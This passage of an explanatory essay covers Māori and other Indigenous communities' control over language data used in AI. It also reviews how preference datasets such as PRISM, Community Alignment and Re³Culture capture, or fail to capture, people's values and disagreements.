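
The clause about uploaded data allows another iwi's radio station to transcribe its archive on Kaituhi without giving Te Hiku authority over the recordings. The station can share them within its own workspace and decide whether to let Te Hiku use them to improve its models. Rongo keeps recordings on the user's phone by default, but a user who shares one, unlike a station using Kaituhi, makes Te Hiku its guardian. Te Hiku then decides on later uses within the licence's stated purposes.

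Some of the terms leave a lot to Te Hiku's judgement. A ban on tracking is fairly clear, but a developer can't tell from the text alone whether a new product fits Māori customs. Te Hiku also calls the document a "living license" and reserves the right to change it. This discretion makes it risky for a company to build a product on the tools, but it means Te Hiku doesn't have to foresee every harmful use. Te Hiku also commits to the principle that any benefit from the data should return to the people it came from and support further work on the language.

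### Requests from both directions

Te Hiku Media does not release its Māori data openly and considers requests under *tikanga*, Māori customs and protocols. The station explains in *Data Sovereignty and the Kaitiakitanga License* (2022) that its small team cannot answer everyone and gives priority to Indigenous communities and the people who support them.

Te Hiku could hardly accept the terms of Mozilla's Common Voice. The Mozilla Data Collective, a newer platform, lists Common Voice datasets under CC0, which lets anyone use them for any purpose without payment or credit. Keoni Mahelona, who leads Te Hiku's technical work, strongly opposed contributing Indigenous data on such terms. *Sovereignty for Under Resourced Languages* (Mahelona, 2022) compared putting data into Common Voice with the eighteenth-century practice of taking artefacts for museums. Mahelona also argued that privileged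 groups may gain the most from public goods. *Māori Data Sovereignty in AI Development*, a University of Waikato report, later noted that Common Voice had no Māori recordings.

Communities that object to CC0 can now use Mozilla's Data Collective, which lets them choose their own licence and decide whether to charge, according to the Open Source Initiative's *Beyond Extraction*. They still have to trust users to keep to the terms.

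Te Hiku has also been on the other side of such a request. It wanted old RNZ recordings to teach its tools more dialects, and the two organisations signed an agreement in December 2023. Ngā Taonga, the national audiovisual archive that holds the recordings, then consulted Māori through an online meeting and direct talks with individuals and iwi. RNZ lists the four conditions that the three organisations settled on:

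- Nobody may profit financially from access to the recordings.
- The archive supplies only material that RNZ has already broadcast and that carries no restrictions.
- Te Hiku may not rebroadcast the recordings or reuse them in ways outside the agreement.
- A review will check whether the tools have become better at handling dialects and at transcribing accurately, especially names that people no longer use.

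RNZ had shared its archive with other media organisations, but never before for AI development. Although the first batch came from a collection already open to the public, the three organisations treated training as a new use that required new permission.

### Whisper

OpenAI took a different approach with Whisper, a speech recogniser it released in September 2022. It trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio from the web, including 1,381 hours of Māori. Te Hiku staff responded in the essay *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in Colonisation* (Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues, 2023). They asked where the developers of such systems had obtained Indigenous data, who had given them access, and who had given them the right to make something new from it and release the result openly. The programmer Simon Willison (2023) quoted these as the essay's main questions.

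In *Māori language governance & removal*, a discussion on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, mmitchell proposed consulting Māori and retraining Whisper without their language. Another participant replied that only OpenAI could do this, since it had published the model but kept the data, and suggested a workaround. Whisper predicts a language label before it transcribes, so a user can set the probability of the Māori label to zero. But this only suppresses Māori transcripts in that user's copy. The model keeps what it learned from the recordings, and other users don't have to change the setting.

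Mahelona joined the discussion to say that Te Hiku wanted to know what the data was, where it came from and how the developers had obtained it, and was not asking for access to it. OpenAI did not respond when the Thomson Reuters Foundation covered the objections in *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns their languages*.

Whisper's accuracy does not settle Te Hiku's questions about permission, but there is a reasonable defence of the model. It is free, and the Waikato researchers found that its largest version transcribed Māori so well that they saw no need to train it further, although they show only a few recordings. Someone who needs captions today may care more about the model's price and accuracy than about its history.

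### What a licence can enforce

The Papa Reo agreement binds only people who sign it, so it does not cover a company that scrapes a public broadcast without signing. New Zealand law gives Te Hiku little help. Kukutai notes that the country has no Māori data sovereignty law and that its Privacy Act does not recognise collective privacy. Sometimes the community does not hold the copyright. Local Contexts' *TK Licenses* describes how an American-led project set out to write licences for traditional knowledge and learned that its partner communities were more worried about material that other people legally owned.

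Local Contexts also manages digital labels that state a community's rules for a recording. The Passamaquoddy, a people of north-eastern North America, have attached them to wax cylinder recordings from 1890 in the Library of Congress. The labels have no legal force, but they help archivists and researchers who want to follow the community's rules. A New Zealand government lab has gone a little further. With Te Hiku's permission, it uses the Kaitiakitanga licence by default for Māori cultural content and embeds the terms in its images, reports and videos, according to Digital.govt.nz's *Sharing cultural content made with the Lab*. Embedding the terms keeps people from losing them by accident, but it won't stop someone from scraping the content anyway.

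Withholding the files is more effective. Te Hiku runs its models behind an interface and keeps its training data, so outsiders can use the recogniser without receiving the models or the data. But Te Hiku is also a broadcaster, and many of the iwi members it serves live far away and depend on its website. *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora* acknowledges that hiding knowledge can keep it from the community's own people. Companies can also access anything the station puts online for these members.

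In October 2025 Te Kāhui Raraunga, the working arm of the iwi leaders' data group, published an AI framework that addresses some of these gaps. It calls for government agencies to monitor their systems for bias, make someone accountable, be open about the algorithms they use, and keep the ability to change or leave a system that proves prejudiced, according to RNZ's *Iwi leaders unveil AI safeguards to protect Māori data* (2025). It also recommends a single government-wide AI policy, an independent monitoring body and a public register of algorithms. Te Kāhui Raraunga's lead technician, Kirikowhai Mikaere, said that people had provided data without really giving permission for its use in AI. The framework would give Māori more influence over what the government buys and builds if agencies adopt it, but it would not by itself oblige a foreign developer to remove recordings from a training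 set.

### Open release and the African licences

Stewardship licences conflict with open-source release. Under the usual definition, an open-source licence cannot exclude any group of people or any kind of use, but Te Hiku's licence prohibits several uses.

Restricting access prevents outside researchers from checking the 92% figure on the same recordings, and it prevents another iwi from using Kaituhi to prepare data for its own recogniser. Te Hiku has itself benefited from openness, since its first recogniser used DeepSpeech, which Mozilla had released freely. Te Hiku acknowledges the value of open technology but argues that most Indigenous people lack the money and engineers to benefit from it, so opening everything would mainly help companies that are already ahead. A community can also share code without giving away anyone's voice recordings. Te Hiku, for example, describes Kōrero Māori,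 its app for collecting speech, as open source.

Two African licences set different terms depending on where the user is based. Under the Nwulite Obodo Open Data Licence, which legal researchers at the University of Pretoria helped to create, users in African and other developing countries may copy and adapt a dataset without charge if they credit its source. Users in richer countries must agree to return some benefit to the community, in money or another form. The South African company Lelapa AI and its academic partners introduced the Esethu framework in 2025 with a set of isiXhosa recordings. The framework's licence lets African organisations use the data commercially for free, while companies from elsewhere pay a fee that goes towards collecting more data.

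These licences make access more predictable than Te Hiku's does, because a user's location is easier to establish than its intentions. They also address Mahelona's point that open data helps the best-equipped users most. But location is a rough substitute for need or good purpose. A multinational could apply through a subsidiary in Nairobi, while a small charity run by Xhosa emigrants in London might face the stricter terms. A location rule also doesn't by itself stop an African company from building a surveillance tool. Enforcement is no easier, since licensors can collect a fee only from a company that admits to using the data.

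### Running a model locally

Communities could avoid some of these problems by running their own models. The Waikato report set out to investigate whether such models could be consistent with *tino rangatiratanga*, or self-determination. But its tests covered only whether freely available models could handle Māori and whether they could run on ordinary graphics cards at the university instead of in overseas data centres.

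Many of the models ran, but most handled Māori poorly. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 partly on English instructions that Google had machine-translated into Māori. The fine-tuned model described the Treaty of Waitangi, the 1840 agreement between Māori and the British Crown, as one between the governments of India and Asia. InternLM2 translated questions instead of answering them. When the researchers then gave unmodified models passages from Māori documents as reference material, NeMo, a model from Mistral and NVIDIA, produced reasonable answers.

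The report's summary gives precise scores, including 82% accuracy for NeMo, but these scores deserve little weight because they don't appear in the tests the report describes. The text also still contains a question to a colleague about what one model's Māori answers are like. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, and global chatbots now write standard Māori fluently.

Even better results would have been little evidence of self-determination, because the tests did not involve an iwi choosing a model, approving its training data or refusing its release. The data included government documents from a web crawl, as well as university theses, and the report does not explain whether their writers agreed to this use. Using a local computer keeps data in the country but does not determine who controls the data.

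Te Taka Keegan, a Māori computer scientist at Waikato, is trying to settle that question for a text-to-speech model. The University of Waikato's *A voice for the future* (2025) reports that Kingsley Eng built the model, which speaks the Waikato-Maniapoto dialect, as Keegan's master's student. The voice comes from less than eight hours of recordings by Ngaringi Katipa, a translator and language teacher whom the project paid. In a test, 68 fluent speakers, including some of Katipa's relatives, correctly told the synthetic voice from the real one 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

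Under ordinary intellectual property rules, Keegan says, the voice belongs to Katipa. From a Māori perspective, it is a treasure from Katipa's ancestors and belongs to the collective. Keegan has therefore not released the model publicly and in 2026 was discussing its guardianship with Katipa's three iwi, Waikato, Maniapoto and Raukawa. They would have to agree on who answers requests and what happens if one iwi objects. They would also need somewhere to run the model, because a company donated hosting and computing power for only a year.

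### Who may speak for a community?

Te Hiku's authority is clear in its own region, because the five iwi own it. Its authority is less obvious elsewhere, because New Zealand has more than 100 iwi and Te Hiku also trained its recogniser on speakers from outside the far north. An organisation that protects a language from outsiders can still restrict its own people's access to it, and some Māori criticise how other Māori organisations control theirs. Karaitiana Taiuru, a Māori writer on data and technology, argues that Māori may be the worst offenders in commercialising the language. Taiuru's examples include an online dictionary that charges its users, and people who created Māori terms for Android phones and Samsung printers but did not share them. Taiuru adds that nobody complains until a Māori-owned business is under threat.

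The Lakota Language Consortium, a non-profit organisation, spent many years recording elders speaking Lakota, an Indigenous language of the North American plains. It also produced dictionaries and textbooks, which it copyrighted. Ray Taken Alive, a Lakota teacher whose grandmother had contributed recordings, objected that Lakota people now had to buy back their own language. In 2022 the tribal council at Standing Rock voted to banish the Consortium from the reservation, NBC News reported that year. The Consortium says that its copyright covers teaching materials and that nobody can own a language.

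Both sides had some Lakota support. Elders had chosen to take part in the recordings, and some Lakota people worked with the Consortium. The council was an elected government, but it had authority only over Standing Rock, and Lakota speakers also live on several other reservations with their own councils. A signed consent form would not have resolved the dispute, because an elder can agree to a recording without having the right to decide for everyone who inherits the language. Projects can reduce the risk of such disputes by agreeing before they record anything who will hold the material, who can get copies and who can change the terms.

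### Permission in preference data

Preference data records only which response an annotator preferred. Suppose an annotator from the far north compares two transcripts of an elder's interview and prefers the one that spells *whakarongo* correctly. The record shows that the annotator wants accurate spelling, but not whether the elder's family agreed to this use of the interview or whether the annotator would want the police to have the same tool. A reward model trained on thousands of such records would learn to favour accurate transcripts, even for purposes the annotators would have refused.

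People's values also cover who may use their data and for what purpose, and they can care about this more than about the quality of a response. Developers could record the terms of each contribution alongside the preferences, or write some limits into a charter. But a model that receives 50 hours of Māori radio to transcribe usually can't check whether the request comes from the station that made the recordings or from a company that copied them. Te Hiku deals with this by asking applicants what they intend to do and making them sign an agreement before they get access.

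## Whose preferences are recorded, and do they reveal values?

A Hula speaker who translates a sentence gives a model an example of the language. An annotator who compares two responses, both of which the model can already write, shows the developer which kind to make more likely. Sentences and recordings mostly determine whether a model can speak a language, but preferences help determine what it says, so speakers who supply only sentences leave that decision to other people.

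Preferences are also harder to collect than translations. The Hula translators needed only a phone and a list of English sentences, but nobody can compare two chatbot responses in Hula until a model can write Hula. Preference collection therefore tends to start in languages that models already handle well.

Preference data is spread unevenly across languages. Chatbot Arena, for example, is a website where visitors vote between two models' answers. According to *mR3* (2025), a paper on multilingual reward models, one public release of about 140,000 of these votes covers 126 languages. English has 52% of the votes, Polish 10%, Russian 7% and Chinese 5%, which leaves an average of about 300 votes for each of the other 122 languages. HelpSteer3, another public dataset, has about 40,000 comparisons in 13 languages. Aya's volunteers, by contrast, wrote request-and-answer pairs in 65 languages.

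*CAPO* (2025) cites four earlier projects that built multilingual preference datasets and notes that none released the data. Its researchers instead used machine translations that people had corrected, treating each corrected version as the preferred one. This can teach a model to be accurate and fluent, but we can't learn anything about people's values from how they correct a verb ending.

Some public bodies and researchers are trying to fill the gap. The French government runs a voting site, and *compar:IA* (2026) describes plans to extend it to other European languages, with a target of tens of thousands of prompts and votes for each. Hula has so few speakers that each would have to vote several times to reach that target. Even for Indonesian, which has far more speakers, *IndoPref* (2025) lists the small number of annotators as a weakness of its new preference dataset and calls for community-driven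 collection.

### PRISM

Most preference datasets also leave out who the annotators were. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield et al., 2024) includes this information for 1,500 people born in 75 countries, who evaluated responses from 21 language models in late 2023. Participants first completed a survey about their background, values and views on how an AI model should behave. They then held six conversations: two about anything they liked, two about something important to them, and two about something controversial in their community or country. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The task took 70 minutes on average and paid £9 an hour.

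PRISM is less global than its list of 75 countries suggests. Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) point out in *PLURAL* that over 40% of participants came from the United States or the United Kingdom and over 65% were white. The imbalance was partly deliberate. Kirk and colleagues wanted samples that matched a national census, which the recruitment website Prolific could supply only for those two countries, and each sample needed at least 300 people. Elsewhere they set quotas to balance the world's regions. But everyone had to speak English and do paid tasks online, so the participants from outside the West were probably unusual in their own countries.

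PRISM showed that a model's ranking depends on who rates it. Compared with their overall rankings, Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among African participants and Llama 7B seven places lower among Asian participants. These shifts may not reflect culture, since rankings from random samples of 100 people also varied a lot. In the American sample, the most popular model was the favourite in only 45% of the conversations in which it appeared, so any single model would give many people an answer they liked less than another. Kirk and colleagues also found that choosing a model by one group's ratings tended to leave other groups worse off.

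Participants disagreed about whether a model should share their values. They rated the importance of this at 54 out of 100 on average, but their answers varied widely. They largely agreed that factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness were important, with averages between 86 and 89. Someone who gives value alignment a low score may want a neutral tool, and a developer who trains a model to match that person's opinions would then be overriding their preference for neutrality.

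Participants' survey answers correlated only weakly with the reasons they later gave for choosing a response. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the conversation, the models or the design of the task may have interfered. Style also affected the ratings. Participants gave higher scores to longer answers and to answers that ended with a question, such as an offer to say more, and lower scores to refusals. These features explained only 6% of the variation in scores. The rest might reflect values, but it might equally reflect the quality of the advice.

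### Why similar answers hide preferences

People can only rate the answers they see. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, compare this to offering an apple or a banana to someone who wants a mamey, a tropical fruit. They also give the example of a user who writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some users would like a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If every candidate reply is secular, the dataset cannot show which users wanted a religious one.

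The researchers, most of them at Meta, tested how often this happens by surveying 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. They prepared 60 everyday requests, such as for travel recommendations or help with writing, and showed each person 20 of them in a local language. Each request came with four answers. The researchers curated three, one balanced and two at opposite ends of some value dimension, and the fourth was the default answer of Llama 3.3, a Meta model.

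The main analysis used two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel found in the World Values Survey. *Traditional* values emphasise religion and established beliefs, while *secular-rational* values emphasise reason and social change. *Survival* values put economic and physical security first, while *self-expression* values put individual autonomy first. A secular-rational or self-expression choice counted as 1, a balanced choice as 0.5, and a traditional or survival choice as 0. Each person's score on a dimension was the average of their choices.

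In all five countries, people's scores centred on "balanced" but spread widely in every direction. Zhang and colleagues then put the same requests to 21 leading models and used GPT-4o to score the answers. In English, all 21 models' answers were almost exclusively on the secular-rational and self-expression side. Only 41% of people matched or exceeded the lowest model score on both dimensions. The other 59% preferred answers that were more traditional, or more concerned with security, than any model's. The models leaned the same way in French, Italian and Portuguese, though less strongly. In Hindi, some moved towards traditional and survival answers.

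The comparison probably overstates how much more people vary than models do. Each person made only about 14 choices that counted towards the two scores, so chance alone would spread out their scores, while each model answered the full set of requests many times. People also chose from answers that the researchers had picked to include opposite extremes, whereas the models wrote their own. But neither difference explains why all 21 models fell on the same side of the balanced answer when people were centred on it.

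A developer who collects preferences usually generates candidate answers by asking one or more models the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of words. If each answer has a 4% chance of being traditional, a set of four has about a 15% chance (1 − 0.96⁴) of containing at least one. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, an average of 15% of sets contained a traditional answer, and 30% contained a survival answer. If 100 people who wanted a traditional answer each saw one such set, about 85 of them would have none to choose. The dataset would record those 85 as preferring one non-traditional answer to another, and recruiting more people like them would only add more records of the same kind. Increasing the randomness didn't reliably help, because it changes the wording more than the values.

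The remedy is to make the candidate responses differ on purpose. Zhang and colleagues call this *negatively correlated sampling*, which means that once a set contains one kind of answer, another of the same kind becomes less likely. They did this by asking one model to write four responses "that represent diverse values". The share of sets with a traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival answer from 30% to 53%.

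They then tested whether this affects what a model can learn. For the opening messages in PRISM, they made three sets of candidate answers: ordinary answers from one model, PRISM's original answers from 21 models, and deliberately varied answers from one model. GPT-4o picked the answer in each set that best fitted a target value, such as traditional values, and the researchers trained models on these choices. With either of the first two sets, the trained models expressed the target value more strongly than the original model in not much more than half of the comparisons, which is close to chance. With the varied answers, they did so in about 70% to 90%. Asking one model for varied answers was therefore more useful than collecting answers from 21 models, because those models all leaned the same way.

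This experiment shows that a preference which hardly ever appears in the data is very hard to learn, even with several training methods. It doesn't show that real users would like the retrained models better, because a language model both made the choices and judged the results.

Zhang and colleagues then collected a dataset called Community Alignment. Annotators in the same five countries chose among four answers, three deliberately varied and one ordinary. The table compares the dataset with PRISM and an early English dataset from Anthropic on helpfulness and harmlessness.

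| | Anthropic's dataset | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Share not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Annotators | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Annotators per prompt | 1 | 1 | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts |
| Median conversations per annotator | Unknown | 6 | 26 |

The fourth row is especially useful for studying disagreement because ten or more people rated each prompt, so a researcher can see a split such as seven to three. When only one person rates each prompt, a researcher can't tell whether two people disagree or were just responding to different prompts. Annotators also explained 44% of their choices in their own words.

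The dataset still has gaps. All five of its languages are widely spoken, and a model wrote the varied answers, so they reflect only the range of values that model produced. Many concerns, such as Te Hiku's about who may use a recording, fall outside the two dimensions. Despite the dataset's name, communities did not run it. An outside advisory group reviewed the plans, but annotators joined as individuals through a data-labelling platform, which paid $28 to $90 an hour.

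### Asking people what they value

Even with well-chosen candidate responses, a preference shows only which response a person chose, not whether their values were the reason. A devout person might prefer a secular reply about grief because it gives better advice. Agarwal and colleagues raise this objection to PRISM and Community Alignment, and derive their training data from a values survey instead.

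In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) asked people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore to state the values behind their answers. They named the resulting dataset Re³Culture. They report more than 700 participants, though their tables count 924 people who completed the questionnaires. The averages in those tables imply that only about 500 went on to answer questions about concrete situations.

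Participants first completed two standard questionnaires. One measures ten basic values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, such as security, tradition and self-direction, and the other measures Hofstede's cultural dimensions. Participants then chose a topic, such as family or work, and wrote three to five principles about how people in their culture should behave. Finally, they picked a concrete question, selected and ranked the relevant values, wrote an answer and listed inappropriate responses.

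Participants ranked values from two perspectives. The *perceived-community* perspective covers what a participant believes their culture expects, even if they disagree with it. The *personal* perspective covers what they think themselves. One participant in Singapore considered whether a person should keep in the background and avoid the spotlight. On behalf of the community, they ranked modesty first, then rewarding competence, then social harmony. Speaking personally, they put rewarding competence first, followed by personal growth and being genuine, and left out modesty and harmony. If participants had been asked only for "Singaporean values," users of the dataset could not tell which of these lists it contained.

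The gap between the two perspectives also appeared in the questionnaires. The gap in the written answers is harder to interpret, because reviewers sent work back if more than 80% of a participant's personal and community answers were highly similar. Reviewers also rejected community answers that they thought represented only a very small minority, and these rejections would have made each culture look more uniform.

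Recruitment limits what the data can show about each country. Participants were paid and had to be at least somewhat familiar with language models. Prolific had only dozens of people available in China and Singapore, so local annotation companies recruited participants there and tried to cover different ages, genders, and regions or ethnic groups. Yao and colleagues aimed for broad coverage and don't claim that the samples match national populations.

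The choice of questions is probably a more serious weakness. Yao and colleagues took candidate questions from real chatbot conversations and existing datasets, and used GPT-5.2 to remove those it classified as factual or unrealistic. They then had several language models answer the remaining questions while role-playing members of different cultures, and kept only the questions on which the answers showed different priorities. If real people disagree on a question but the role-played answers didn't reflect that, the question could have been removed before any participant saw it. The values offered with each question also came from these answers, although participants could add their own.

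Participants had some say in which questions they used, since they could use only those they rated at least 4 out of 5 for importance to their culture, distinctiveness and realism. Their choices varied somewhat by country. Singaporeans chose religion and politics about two percentage points more often each than the four-country average, and Chinese participants chose family slightly more often. But Microsoft Research Asia and its university partners designed the study and prepared the questions, so Re³Culture would be at about Level 2 on the scale of control that the Hula project's researchers proposed.

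### Differences between groups and between situations

Yao and colleagues used the Schwartz questionnaire to compare differences in values within countries with differences between them. Averaged across the ten values, the gap was 0.306 points on a six-point scale between demographic groups within a country and 0.354 points between countries. A developer who trains a model on data from, say, young people from Tokyo could therefore misrepresent Japan almost as badly as one who uses data from another country in the study.

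The result of this comparison depends on which countries it includes. China, Japan and South Korea share a Confucian history, and a study that included Brazil or Nigeria might find larger gaps between cultures. Some of the 0.306 is probably noise, because the demographic groups are smaller than the national samples, so their averages are less precise. But random samples of a country's participants came closer to the national result than samples restricted to one group did, which suggests that the differences between groups are partly real.

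In a different test, Yao and colleagues checked whether a person whose questionnaire ranks one value above another, such as self-direction above conformity, ranks them the same way when answering a concrete question. They used GPT-5.4 to match the values that participants had chosen for each question to Schwartz's ten values, then checked whether the questionnaire ranked pairs of those values in the same order. The orders matched about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

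People's priorities shifted with the topic. On questions about law, rights and social justice, conformity had a weight of 0.201 and self-direction 0.153, averaged over the four cultures. On questions about personal life choices, self-direction had 0.361 and conformity 0.115. A person may reasonably think both that people should obey the law and that they should choose their own careers, but a single ranking of the ten values cannot represent both opinions.

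Measurement problems might explain some of the poor match. Participants typically chose about three values from a short menu, and the language model then had to assign each one to a single broad category. Errors in this process would push the result towards 50%. A person's own questionnaire also did better than those of people with very different profiles, so it contains some information about the individual, but it is a poor guide to what that person would want in a particular case. A survey can still describe real differences between populations, because averaging over many people removes much of the noise.

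### Simulated people

Recruiting people is expensive, so some researchers ask a language model to answer as members of a community instead. Yao and colleagues tested this by telling models which culture to answer for, known as cultural prompting, and by giving them the age, gender and other details of individual participants. On the Schwartz questionnaire, both methods brought the models' answers closer to those of real people. But a random subset of real participants still represented its country better than the simulations did, whether the model was general, regional or fine-tuned on cultural data.

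The simulated people were too similar to one another. When the researchers varied the demographic details, the simulated answers differed less than those of real groups. The simulations matched adults under 45 better than older adults, and in Singapore they matched the Chinese, Malay and Indian participants better than members of smaller groups such as Eurasians. For nearly every culture, they matched what participants thought their community believed better than what participants believed themselves. This would make sense if models learn about a culture mostly from what people write about it in public.

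The settings may have exaggerated how similar the simulated answers were. Each simulated person with a demographic profile answered once, with the model's randomness set low, so most of the variation had to come from the profile. Real people of the same age, gender and region disagree for many reasons that no profile lists. More randomness would produce more varied answers, but they might not vary the way real people's answers do.

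Misrepresentation by simulated data is a particular risk for languages with few annotators, where developers are most tempted to use it. The groups that simulations represent worst, such as older people, are also likely to be the hardest to recruit. A developer who simulates older speakers instead of recruiting them would probably get the opinions of younger ones.

### What a preference leaves out

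Yao and colleagues also went back to PRISM to find out why people had preferred one response to another. They selected 200 users and looked at their conversations about personal values or controversial subjects, where values should matter most. They then used GPT-5.4 to label the reasons participants mentioned in comments written after 775 of these conversations. A comment could contain more than one reason.

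| Reason mentioned | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 55.7% |
| Factual accuracy | 29.5% |
| Fluency | 17.4% |
| Range of viewpoints | 11.7% |
| Agreement with the user's values | 11.4% |

Values came up in roughly 88 of the 775 conversations. If values were driving the choices, participants should mention them more often when the chosen and rejected responses expressed very different values. Yao and colleagues divided the comparisons into four groups by how much the expressed values differed. From the most similar group to the most different, the shares mentioning values were 5.7%, 15.5%, 13.9% and 10.4%, so there was no steady increase.

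The 11.4% figure probably underestimates how often values influenced a choice. Kirk and colleagues asked for comments on the whole conversation, including what an ideal one would look like, and not specifically for the reason behind a choice. People may also call an answer helpful because they agree with it. Zhang and colleagues' work suggests another explanation, since PRISM's candidate answers leaned towards the same values and gave people few chances to choose between different ones. Even the group with the greatest differences may not have differed much compared with the range across the world's population.

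Community Alignment would allow a better test, because its candidate responses were deliberately varied and many of its annotators explained individual choices. Until someone runs that test, the low figure is good evidence that developers can't treat PRISM's ratings as a record of values, but much weaker evidence that people don't care about values when they use a chatbot.

Asking people to write an answer instead of choosing one does not fully reveal their values, because people with different values can write similar answers. In Re³Culture, one participant from Singapore and one from China wrote that media companies should be held responsible for spreading misinformation. Their answers scored 0.85 on a similarity measure where 1 means the same meaning. But the Singaporean participant gave a single value, sharing only accurate and verified information, while the Chinese participant put public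 safety and social order first, followed by holding large platforms accountable for the harm they cause.

The difference would matter if a newspaper had a verified report of a leak at a chemical plant and officials feared that publishing it would cause a panic. Someone who cares most about accurate information would have a reason to favor publishing, while someone who cares most about public order may want to wait until the evacuation is ready. Yao and colleagues didn't ask about this case, and both participants might have made exceptions. But a model trained only on the participants' answers about misinformation would have no basis for predicting that they might disagree.

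This kind of difference also occurs within a country. Two Singaporeans agreed that neighbours should not pressure anyone to set the air conditioning to 25°C during a heatwave. One stressed educating people with facts and using resources wisely, the other freedom and voluntary participation. They might well disagree about a public campaign to save electricity. Yao and colleagues picked these examples because they pair similar answers with different values, so the examples don't show how common the pattern is.

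Yao and colleagues conclude that developers should ask people explicitly for their priorities. To check that the stated priorities were meaningful, they had a language model judge whether each answer was consistent with its writer's ranked values. The model judged 95.3% of answers consistent, and 84.5% when they swapped the top two values. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because human reviewers had already returned any answer that didn't reflect the stated ranking. People may also choose an answer intuitively and then find values to justify it.

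Explicit rankings are also slow to produce. Each Re³Culture participant had to complete 12 questions or work for three hours, and reviewers asked for revisions if more than half of a person's answers had taken under eight minutes. A small language community could not collect hundreds of thousands of judgements this way, but it could record reasons for a smaller number, as the Hula reviewers already do when they comment on a translation that needs changing.

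## What happens when members of a community disagree about values?

In northern Nigeria the word *aboki* means "friend", but in the south it can be an insult. Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues (2025) met this problem while building *AfriHate*, a dataset of hate speech and abuse in 15 African languages. A dataset can record both readings and people's reasons for them, but a program that hides abusive posts must either hide or show each post, so someone has to decide what it does when speakers disagree.

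Projects mostly handle disagreement in five ways, often in combination. Some leave the decision to elders or language experts. *The Uli Dataset* (Arora, Jinadoss et al., 2023) describes how activists in India discussed the abusive tweets they had labelled differently. AfriHate used a majority vote, and both projects also published each annotator's labels. The developers of Apertus, Switzerland's national model, wrote a charter and surveyed people about it.

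| Procedure | Example | Effect on the disagreement | Who tends to lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorities decide | Elders who review Hula translations | Resolves it | Members who reject the authority's view |
| Members discuss until they agree | Pairs of Uli annotators | Resolves some of it, and can expose an unclear question | People with little time or confidence |
| The majority decides | AfriHate's final labels | Resolves it, and hides it if only the result survives | Anyone regularly in the minority |
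| The project keeps every label | Data released by Uli and AfriHate | Records it | Depends on who uses the data later |
| A survey approves a charter | Apertus | Mostly hides it | People who would apply the principles differently |

### Elders and language experts

Deferring to a recognised authority is quick and takes little effort. Elders lead the review of Hula translations, and Te Hiku's language specialists decided which transcription errors they could tolerate. AfriHate appointed a native speaker to lead the work in each language and control the quality of the annotations.

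Deferring to elders is easy to defend when the dispute is about the language itself, since an elder may know idioms that a younger translator has never heard. But the Hula reviewers also check whether translations are culturally appropriate, and fluent speakers have no special knowledge of whether, for example, a health leaflet should mention contraception. A younger speaker might understand the elders' objection and still think it wrong. If the elders get their way, people who later use the text see only the approved wording. Members still know who made the decision and whom to complain to, which they wouldn't if a majority of anonymous annotators had decided.

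### Discussion until people agree

Uli is a browser tool that hides abusive posts from the people they target. Its developers, at the Indian organisation Tattle Civic Tech and elsewhere, wanted labels from people who had encountered or responded to such abuse. They recruited activists and researchers who were women or LGBTQIA+ to label nearly 8,000 tweets in each of Hindi, Tamil and Indian English.

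Four researchers on the team first spent three months labelling small batches and simplifying the categories. They opened the work to the activists once their own agreement score passed 0.3, where 1 is perfect agreement. The activists started in pairs. Both members of a pair labelled the same hundred posts and discussed the ones they disagreed on, then repeated this two or three times.

Some disagreements came from misreading the guidelines. Others arose because the developers had removed the names of the people addressed, so each annotator imagined a recipient and judged the post accordingly. A post telling someone to shut up might seem merely rude if the recipient is a male politician, but like gendered abuse if she is a trans activist.

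The team responded by splitting the question in two, so that annotators judged whether a post was gendered abuse when aimed at a person of marginalised gender and, separately, when aimed at anybody else. For 6,058 of the 23,266 posts (26%), at least one annotator answered the two questions differently. With a single question, those annotators would have had to guess the recipient, and different guesses would have been indistinguishable from different values in the dataset.

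Plenty of disagreement remained. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha, a measure on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

| Question | English | Hindi | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it gendered abuse if aimed at somebody else? | 0.402 | 0.396 | 0.488 |
| Is it gendered abuse if aimed at a person of marginalised gender? | 0.258 | 0.314 | 0.411 |
| Is it explicit or aggressive? | 0.350 | 0.501 | 0.721 |

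Arora and colleagues could not tell why the Tamil group agreed more. The posts and the annotators' backgrounds differed between languages, and the annotators may also have interpreted the guidelines differently. Some of the disagreement also came from individual annotators being inconsistent. The team accidentally sent a few posts to the same annotators more than once, and on five of those posts people contradicted their earlier answers.

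Discussion takes a lot of time, and some annotators had much less to give than others. Of the 20 who started, 16 finished. The core team included speakers of all three languages, which Arora and colleagues doubt would have been feasible with ten languages. A senior or talkative partner may also win an argument without being right.

The annotators shared a cause, which probably made agreement easier and left out anyone who might have defended the posts. This seems reasonable for Uli. The activists its developers interviewed did not mind if the tool hid too much, since it changes only what its own user sees. If a social media company used the same labels to delete posts for everybody, the people who wrote the posts would have a much stronger claim to take part.

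### Majority vote

AfriHate's annotators labeled tweets as hateful, abusive or neutral. For most languages, three or four native speakers judged each tweet, and the final label required two votes out of three or three out of four. This rule produces no label when three annotators choose three different categories or four split two against two.

Agreement between annotators, measured with a version of the kappa statistic, ranged from 0.46 in Somali and Tigrinya to 0.81 in Kinyarwanda and Zulu. With three categories, these scores mean that two annotators gave the same label to about 64% of tweets in the lowest-scoring languages and about 87% in the highest.

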